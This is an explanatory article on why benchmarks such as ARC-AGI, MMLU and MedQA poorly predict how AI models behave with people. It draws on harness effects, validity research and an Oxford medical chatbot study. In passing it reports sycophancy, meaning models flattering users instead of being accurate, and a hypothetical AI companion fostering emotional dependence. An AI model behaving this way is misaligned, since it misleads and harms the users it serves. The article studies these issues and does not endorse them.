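# Why benchmarks such as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus do not show how AI behaves with people

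## What do ARC and exam-style benchmarks measure?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and governments use them to judge how good the model is. Exam-style benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, like those in a school or licensing exam. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a series of visual puzzles and small games that require no schooling. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, started it in 2019 as a test of general intelligence. The model works alone on both kinds of benchmark. Most people use AI in conversation, where they describe a problem in their own words, judge the reply and decide whether to act on it. Critics doubt that scores from a model working alone can predict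 how such conversations turn out.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the paper that introduced ARC, describes a benchmark as a set of inputs with known correct outputs, which an evaluator uses to score a system's responses. Anyone can repeat the test, every system faces the same items, and a run costs little. Chollet contrasts this with human review, in which judges watch a system respond and grade it. Human review is expensive, subjective and impossible to automate, so researchers rarely use it, although makers of commercial chatbots rely on it along with other methods.

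ARC and exam-style benchmarks test the model alone. People write the tasks and may take the same test for comparison, but no one interacts with the model while it works.

In psychological testing, a construct is the quality that a test is designed to measure, such as reasoning or medical knowledge. Construct validity is how well the test measures that quality, and predictive validity is how well its scores predict some outcome outside the test. For example, a written driving exam may measure knowledge of traffic law very well but predict crashes poorly.

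AI benchmarks can show the same gap. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a trial of those two and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. The index may still rank models in the right order for such work, but the top rank did not mean that a model could do the job.

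### Exam-style question sets

The best-known exam-style benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is much harder. Its 448 questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and are written so that a web search is little help. Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Leading models exceeded the experts' score in 2024.

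Medical benchmarks such as MedQA use the format of licensing exams. A typical question gives a patient's age, symptoms and test results in a paragraph, then lists several diagnoses or treatments to choose from. Google's Med-PaLM model answered 67.6% of MedQA's US-style questions correctly in late 2022, above the roughly 60% that usually counts as a pass.

Exam-style benchmarks are simple to score, since a program only has to compare the model's choice with the answer key. They measure knowledge and the reasoning needed to apply it to a problem that someone else has already stated clearly and completely. In medical exams, for example, the exam writer has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in clinical language. Models may also have memorised some answers, because questions and answers from public tests circulate online and can end up in training data.

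### An ARC puzzle, from examples to answer

ARC puzzles require the solver to work out an unstated rule from a few pairs of input and output grids, rather than recall stored facts. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a small puzzle from the original set in which every grid is three cells wide and three high. Each row of the input grid has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output grid, say red for the left, yellow for the middle and green for the right.

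Suppose the first example has a grey cell on the right in the top row, in the middle in the second row and on the left in the bottom row, and the output rows are green, yellow and red. Several rules would explain this pair, including one that always turns the top row green. Now suppose a second example has grey on the left in the top row and on the right in the two rows below, and the output is red, green, green. The top row is now red, so a row's place in the grid can't determine its colour, but the position of its grey cell explains both examples. The test input has grey in the middle, on the left and in the middle again, so the answer is yellow, red, yellow.

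The solver must produce the whole grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Solvers commonly get two attempts. Language models generally receive the grids as arrays of digits, one digit per colour, while people see a picture.

Other puzzles have different rules. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) mentions completing a pattern, moving objects as if gravity pulled on them, and deleting everything except the largest structure. A puzzle typically comes with two to six examples, and the next puzzle has a new rule, so practice on one should help little with another.

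### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet designed ARC because AI researchers were measuring progress by comparing programs with people at particular tasks, such as chess or video games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well has shown an ability to learn. A program's skill at chess does not necessarily show this ability, because its developers can produce the skill by giving the program as much built-in knowledge or practice data as they like.

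Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Schematically, each task contributes the expected value of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions over a chosen scope of tasks, with a weight for how much each task matters.

Chollet defines these terms exactly, using algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The definitions all refer to the shortest program that solves a task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the program still missing, given the system's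 initial state and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If that simplest program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence, however well the system performs.

Suppose two systems reach equal skill on a task, and its generalisation difficulty is the same for both. If priors and experience add up to 0.5 for one system and 1.0 for the other, the first gets twice the credit.

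Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. ARC is a practical substitute designed to keep the fraction's denominator small. The examples are few, the rules are new, and the puzzles draw only on what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry that humans seem to have from birth. However, a published score on the grid puzzles is only the share of puzzles solved. It does not account for how much a model practised beforehand, so it is harder to interpret when a developer has trained the model on many similar puzzles.

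The definition also depends on its scope, because someone has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each gets. Chollet says the result is relative to that decision. For human-like intelligence, he would give weight only to tasks that matter in human life. ARC's scope is much narrower. The ability on the Core Knowledge list closest to social life is seeing that one moving object is chasing another.

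Chollet deliberately left people out of ARC. In the Turing test, a human judge questions a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Chollet considers this test a distraction for the field because it relies on unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence themselves. ARC avoids that unreliability by removing both the judge and the conversation.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

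Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the tests and runs competitions on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation now calls the 2019 puzzles ARC-AGI-1. Their grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

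The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which the model keeps learning from the examples in each puzzle as it tries to solve it. Late that year OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, made the first real advance by general-purpose systems.

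ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but used harder rules, and solvers often had to apply several in sequence. The foundation tested every puzzle on members of the public, more than 400 people in all, who took about five minutes per puzzle. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The foundation itself doubts whether a high score on these puzzles shows the ability that Chollet defined. Answers to ARC puzzles are easy to check automatically, so a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass the check, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. One piece of evidence comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt used digits and did not mention ARC or colours,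 but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

Researchers at the technology company Cognizant trained a small model from scratch on ARC data alone. It has 75 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while large language models have billions or more. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored about 17%. A system that has only processed coloured grids can thus match much larger language models on the original test, so a good score does not by itself indicate any wider ability.

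Beger and colleagues examined construct validity directly. If a model has learned the rule of a puzzle, it should be able to do more with the rule than fill in one grid. They gave five leading models the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and five further jobs for each:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that does
- repair a pair that breaks it
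- work backwards from an output to a possible input

Individual models passed all five on between 21% and 58% of puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their scores on the ordinary test. GPT-5.4 solved one puzzle in the usual way and then failed every additional job. The drop overstates the gap in understanding, because passing five is harder than passing one and the researchers ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. But models also contradicted rules they had written down correctly, which the stricter pass mark does not explain.

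### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo an action or click any cell. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what it learned in the earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

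The *ARC-AGI-3* report sets strict design rules for its games, which may not contain numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, or cultural conventions such as green for "go". They must also differ from existing video games and from one another. Some include guards or other figures that seem to pursue goals, but these follow fixed rules. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. No other person takes part, so when the foundation calls the games "interactive", it means that a model interacts with a game.

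Scoring depends on how many actions the model needs. Ten members of the public try each game without preparation. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finished it by number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, *h*. If the model finishes the level in *a* actions, its score is

level score = min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. One that takes twice the human number earns 25%. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on a single level from dominating the result. (The report's text puts the highest possible level score at 115%, although the formula as printed would allow 132%.)

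A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Unfinished levels score zero, and the game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the mean of all game scores.

Because of these choices, the score measures how efficiently a player learns, and a slow but successful player does badly. A player who completes three of five levels at the human pace and then gives up scores 6 ÷ 15, or 40%, while one who completes all five at half that pace scores 25%.

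The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because a game qualified only if at least two of its ten testers completed every level. Many games exceeded that minimum, but the average person does not score 100%. OpenAI used the official records of play to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

### Where the scores stand

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models, at 0.50%. By November, *Results*, the ARC Prize foundation's running table, listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

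A high score on one version of ARC can poorly predict performance on a later version with a new format. Inkling 2 Small, a model that the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but 2.55% on the third.

Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from a change in how the foundation runs the test. A language model needs a harness to play the games. This is the software around the model that handles its memory, tools and successive requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July that two changes to the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still look up its recent moves and brief notes on them. It also dropped the oldest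 part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises old material.

Chollet accepted such settings if they are general-purpose, open to all customers, and reported along with the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Harnesses built for the benchmark are still not allowed, and the foundation had good reason for that rule. A harness that Duke University researchers developed on a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

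The foundation now reports results under two labels. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which carry the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the adapter.

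The same split appears in later models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's annual results, gives Standard-harness scores that can stand beside the figures in the running table:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, running table | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
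| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The harness affects how models rank as well as what they score. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 in the running table but trails it by almost eleven points on the Standard harness. Comparing scores from different harnesses is even more misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the older model had taken the test with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its coverage.

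The competition results of 4 December 2026 also show rapid progress. Yi-Chia Chen, competing for the Fields Model initiative, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and four teams passed the 85% threshold, which no team had reached before. According to the initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the winning system ran on open-source AI without an internet connection. On ARC-AGI-3, the best competition entry scored 72.56%, and the grand prize for that track remains unclaimed.

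ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a step change in capability and reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the foundation repeats its warning from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that top marks would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and goals set in advance, and the foundation acknowledges that the real world is more complex and open-ended. The benchmark's next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and, as Faisal reports, will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

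## Why might a high score say little about behaviour with people?

Critics of benchmarks rarely deny that a model with a high score on ARC or a medical exam has some real ability. Their doubt about its value as a forecast rests on an argument with five steps:

1. What happens when people use a model depends on the model, the person, the interface between them and how long the use goes on.
2. A model-alone test varies only the model. It fixes the person, the interface and the time, or leaves them out.
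3. The score therefore predicts what happens in use only if person, interface and time vary little, or if they affect every model in the same way.
4. In real use they vary a lot, and they affect some models more than others.
5. So the score alone is a poor guide to what happens when people use the model.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on step 4, a factual claim that may be true of only some uses.

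### What a model-alone test leaves out

The idea that an outcome depends on more than the machine is old in safety engineering. Engineers who dealt with hazardous materials used to check each component of a process separately and treat those checks together as a check on the whole. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that this method fails where people and software interact freely, because whether anyone is harmed depends on the combination of the two.

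The Google DeepMind group divides evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation tests the model and its technical parts. Human interaction evaluation studies people as they use the system. Systemic impact evaluation looks at effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, which can matter even when they are too small to detect in any one user.

Misinformation shows why all three layers are needed. A capability test can measure how often a model states falsehoods. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the product labels machine-made content, so researchers have to study users. Damage to public knowledge also depends on things like whether a country has institutions that check facts. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". They collected every safety evaluation of generative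 AI they knew of up to October 2023 and found few in the other two layers. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) still describes capability benchmarks as the dominant standard.

### Interaction without people

Some newer benchmarks are called interactive, but an interactive test need not involve people. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as interactive if the system acts in a loop with something outside itself, if what it meets next depends on what it did before, and if that dependence matters to the judgement. The outside thing may be a user, a software tool, a simulated environment or another AI system. A long dialogue does not qualify if all its questions are fixed in advance.

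ARC-AGI-3 is interactive, because each key press or click changes the grid that the model receives next. *ARC Prize 2025* uses "interactive reasoning" to contrast the games with the static puzzles of the first two versions. But the model is interacting with a game, which has no beliefs for the model to change and can't misunderstand advice or come to rely on it. A user usually has a goal in mind and may describe it badly. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) presents recordings of people thinking aloud as they play, but they are exploring a game, not working with a model.

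*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 46 short, puzzling stories, each with a hidden explanation. A model had up to 20 rounds to ask a judge yes-or-no questions or propose a solution. No model solved any of the stories without asking questions, and the best solved 30.4% with them, so the test measures something that a fixed question would miss. However, the judge is another AI model that holds the answer. The same collection includes a "Trust Game", in which two models repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Its main score is a model's average payoff per round, which doesn't measure whether people would or should trust the model.

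Written tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, need similar care. In one such benchmark, the model reads invented conversations among several characters and answers questions about what each of them believes. The subject is social, but the test is still an exam with scored answers about a fixed text, and the characters never respond to the model. A model could follow their beliefs perfectly and still overlook a misunderstanding by its own user, or notice the misunderstanding and exploit it.

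The user's theory of mind may matter too. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises a study by Riedl and Weidmann, who estimated how well people solved problems alone and with AI. These were distinct abilities, and a person's theory of mind predicted only the ability to work with AI. A test without users cannot measure differences in this ability.

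### When the missing factors change the result

A test can leave something out and still make useful predictions. Suppose model A scores 90 on a benchmark and model B scores 80, but each scores 15 points lower when a person uses it to do the tasks. Users then reach 75 with A and 65 with B. The benchmark scores are higher than what users achieve, but they still give the correct ranking of the models and the correct difference between them.

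Now suppose that A writes dense answers that beginners misread. Beginners lose 30 points with A and 5 with B, so they reach 60 with A and 75 with B. Experts lose 5 points with either model, so they reach 85 with A and 75 with B. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the model depends on who is using it. A single score per model therefore can't rank the two models correctly for both groups.

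*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that separates the contributions of model, person and interface. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator, with at least ten attempts each. They randomly assigned each participant to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model that rewrote the prompts without telling the user. They then used software to measure how closely each result resembled the target.

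People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from users adapting their prompts to what the newer model could do, even though they weren't told which model they had. A benchmark with a fixed set of prompts would have measured only about half of the benefit. The interface also mattered, since automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3.

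This is good evidence that people and interfaces change the size of a model's advantage. It is weaker evidence against using fixed prompts to rank models, because the model that did better on them also did better with users. The task was also unusually forgiving, because participants could see the target and the result side by side and knew at once when an attempt had failed. People who ask for legal or medical advice often can't check the answer this way.

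*ChatBench* (2025) found that when a model answered questions alone in free text, its accuracy was on average within about 10 percentage points of the accuracy of people using it. However, the model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict their results on individual questions.

### Three gaps between test and use

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, make the fullest case for testing with people. They object that most evaluations score single replies, treat all users as one "universal" user, and examine what a model produces rather than how it affects people. Their article is a position paper and reports no experiment. Together with the argument above, their objections point to three gaps, which are worth discussing separately because better tests of the model alone could narrow some more than others.

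**Users affect both what the model is asked and what happens with its answer.** Exam writers supply the relevant facts, but users may leave some out. They may then follow, misread or ignore the answer. Users also differ in expertise, language and state of mind, and models may respond to those differences. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user seemed to be, and produced more toxic output in response to African American English than to Standard American English. Including vague, incomplete or dialect prompts in a benchmark could cover part of this gap, but the benchmark would still not show what users do with the replies.

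**Some harms develop only over many conversations.** Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Every reply passes a safety test and none is harmful by itself, but the student gradually hands decisions over to the system and comes to depend on it emotionally.

Longer tests without people can catch some effects of time. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a study of 15 leading models whose performance fell by about 39% on average when they received the same instructions over several turns instead of all at once. But that drop occurred within one conversation. Over months the user changes too, and a test can only detect that if it includes a real user.

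Some outcomes, such as trust, changed beliefs and dependence, are states of the person and do not appear in a model's output. Dependence here means continued use that a person finds hard to reduce or that leaves them less able to manage without the system. An evaluator can find manipulative wording in a reply, but as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, this does not show that the wording influenced anybody's decision.

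They describe the missing link as a causal chain in which a property of the model leads to some behaviour, the behaviour changes how the user sees things, and this changes what the user does during the conversation and afterwards. For example, a developer might train a model to sound sympathetic. The model then responds warmly to a user with depression, who begins to treat it as a source of care and puts off seeing a professional. A test of the model's replies would measure the warmth but not the delay in treatment.

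Ibrahim and colleagues do not conclude that every test needs human participants. Once experiments with people have linked a pattern in a model's replies to a particular effect, developers can look for that pattern with an inexpensive automated test. The experiments are then evidence that the test is valid, at least for people and uses similar to those studied.

### Broad claims from narrow tests

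An older criticism applies to claims based on benchmarks in any subject. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has an odd assortment of rooms, including one for carrots and one for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

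Raji and colleagues criticised the way researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can represent a general ability, because every dataset is finite and reflects the circumstances in which it was made. They add that developers often chose tasks because the data was easy to get. They cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

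ARC is harder to criticise for arbitrary selection, because Chollet started from an explicit theory of intelligence and a list of the knowledge that puzzles may require. It was also never presented as a measure of social behaviour, so the critique doesn't undermine it as a test of how efficiently a system learns new rules. The critique does apply to anyone who treats a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that a model will be a good tutor or adviser. The ARC Prize Foundation denies that top marks on its games would prove AGI, although its definition of AGI can be read as covering teaching and comforting other people, since humans can learn both.

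In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched more than 46,000 papers from leading AI conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

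The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also selected papers presented as benchmarks, so it does not show how many studies with people exist elsewhere. Although 13.0% of the benchmarks used human ratings, grading a model's answers is different from using them.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how a high score may not generalise even within mathematics. The AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may not do well on the same problems with awkward numbers. The difference between exam questions and conversations with patients is much larger.

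A separate study of people does not automatically make a benchmark score evidence of how AI behaves with them. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a model that does well on legal questions and a law firm that finds its lawyers catch errors in AI-drafted work. Both findings may be sound, but the benchmark tested a bare model on supplied texts, while the firm tested a product with search tools on its own cases, after its own staff had reviewed the output. The benchmark result is therefore not evidence that the firm's procedure works. It would be relevant only if someone showed that a higher score on the legal questions leads to fewer errors after review. Reynolds notes that sellers of legal research tools claimed in advertisements that the tools' design kept them free of hallucinations, or invented content. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more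 than 17% of queries.

### Does general ability carry over to people?

Defenders of benchmarks have good reason to expect scores to carry over, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even on quite different subjects. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores.

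Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. If models have something like it, it should help them deal with people too. Explaining a diagnosis or spotting a confused question takes knowledge, language and reasoning, all of which benchmarks test.

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Someone choosing among this year's best models learns less from the correlation than they might expect from its size.

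It is also unclear why scores rise together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also from Epoch AI, describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies all the scores, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Besides the general pattern, Epoch AI found a weak second one in which Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at carrying out tasks with software and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It takes this as slight evidence for the contingent view. If that view is right, behaviour with people will improve only as far as developers work on it directly.

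The more serious difficulty is that these correlations come from tests without users. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, none of which needed human scoring or more than one turn. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning ranked the models so similarly that they hardly seemed to measure different things. Safety benchmarks agreed much less, and those meant to measure the same quality, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues caution that this need not mean the tests are bad, because a quality like bias may have several independent parts.

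*Safetywashing* (2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely tracked general capability, but that measures of sycophancy correlated negatively with it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate or giving good advice. The models tested are old, and the direction may have changed since, but the result shows that a general factor in exam scores need not extend to how a model treats its users, even when this is measured without a real user.

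### Can a better model make up for its users?

A more specific reply is that capable models make up for people's mistakes. They can ask for a missing symptom, identify a false assumption in a question, or rephrase an answer the user misunderstood. If so, differences between users should matter less as models improve, and step 4 of the critics' argument should become less true.

Jahani and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. They assume that the quality of a result is 1 − e^(−*θsx*), where *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* is the user's skill at writing prompts and *x* is the effort the user puts in. Each unit of effort costs the user *k*. A user who stops when more effort is no longer worth its cost ends up with

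quality = 1 − *k* ÷ (*θs*)

Suppose *k* is 0.1. With a model of capacity 0.5, a user with skill 1 reaches a quality of 0.8 and a user with skill 0.5 reaches 0.6. With a model of capacity 1, they reach 0.9 and 0.8. Doubling the model's capacity improves both users' results and halves the gap between them.

*SWE-Journey* (2026) found similar evidence in programming when it tested coding assistants with different user personas, some of which made vague requests. Stronger models were generally better at working out what the user wanted, finding the right code and changing it. The weakest models looked in the wrong place in more than half of their turns, and small models tended to stick to their mistakes when a user correctly hinted at the answer.

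The reply is persuasive when a request is badly expressed and the user can recognise a good result, but much less so for the other gaps. The formula assumes that users contribute only prompts and that a better output is always better for them. It has no term for a user who accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. It also does not cover a user who wants to hear that a bad plan is good, since a capable model could supply more convincing agreement as easily as better advice. A model that reliably fixes people's mistakes might even increase dependence, because people would have less reason to learn to avoid making them.

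### What isolation is good for

Testing a model alone also lets researchers measure small improvements quickly, which is hard to do in studies with people. Raji and colleagues trace modern benchmarks to research on speech recognition and machine translation that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1980s. The field had a reputation for attractive theories and little measurable progress. DARPA gave every team the same data, the same task and an independent scorer. Teams that had been getting experimental results about twice a year could then test a change every hour and see small improvements.

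Xuan and colleagues defend fixed tests on similar grounds. Comparing systems and repeating a measurement are harder with people. Two groups of participants are never identical, and a participant who has worked with one model brings that experience to the next. If users do better with a new model, the cause may be the model, who was recruited, or a change in the public's familiarity with AI. A developer checking whether last night's change to a model improved its reasoning has good reason to test it without people.

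A test can give the same result every time and still fail to predict whether users will follow bad advice. Xuan and colleagues therefore want interactive evaluation to supplement fixed tests when the ability being tested includes interaction, but they warn against turning every evaluation into an expensive simulation.

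## Do people with a model do as well as the model alone?

Researchers can test the critics' argument by comparing how a model alone, people alone and people who can use the model do on the same tasks. If a model's own score is a good predictor of how people do with it, they should do about as well as the model does alone, or at least do better with models that score higher.

### The Oxford medical study

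*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two medical scenarios and responded as if the problem had come up at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that led them to that choice.

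Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the relevant conditions for each. An answer earned credit if it contained at least one listed condition.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times, with no participant involved.

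| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

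On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one, but still did so less than half the time. Chatbot users and the control group did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct action. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

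The gap between model and user was much smaller for choosing an action than for naming conditions, partly because the models themselves were not very good at choosing an action. For Llama 3, that smaller gap was not statistically significant. The often-quoted fall from 94.9% to 34.5% is for naming conditions, which matters less to a patient's safety than the choice of action.

### Where the right answers went

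When GPT-4o had the full scenario, it named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, it mentioned one about 66% of the time, a drop of about 29 percentage points before participants had any good suggestion to act on. Fewer than 35% of participants then put a relevant condition in their final answer, a further drop of about 31 points.

The first loss suggests that participants left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 of the opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those conversations the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times report, describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains lasting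 an hour but not how often they came or exactly where they were. The model suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

The models also made mistakes that better users could not easily have prevented. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In another two, a model focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the scenario. In one case, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

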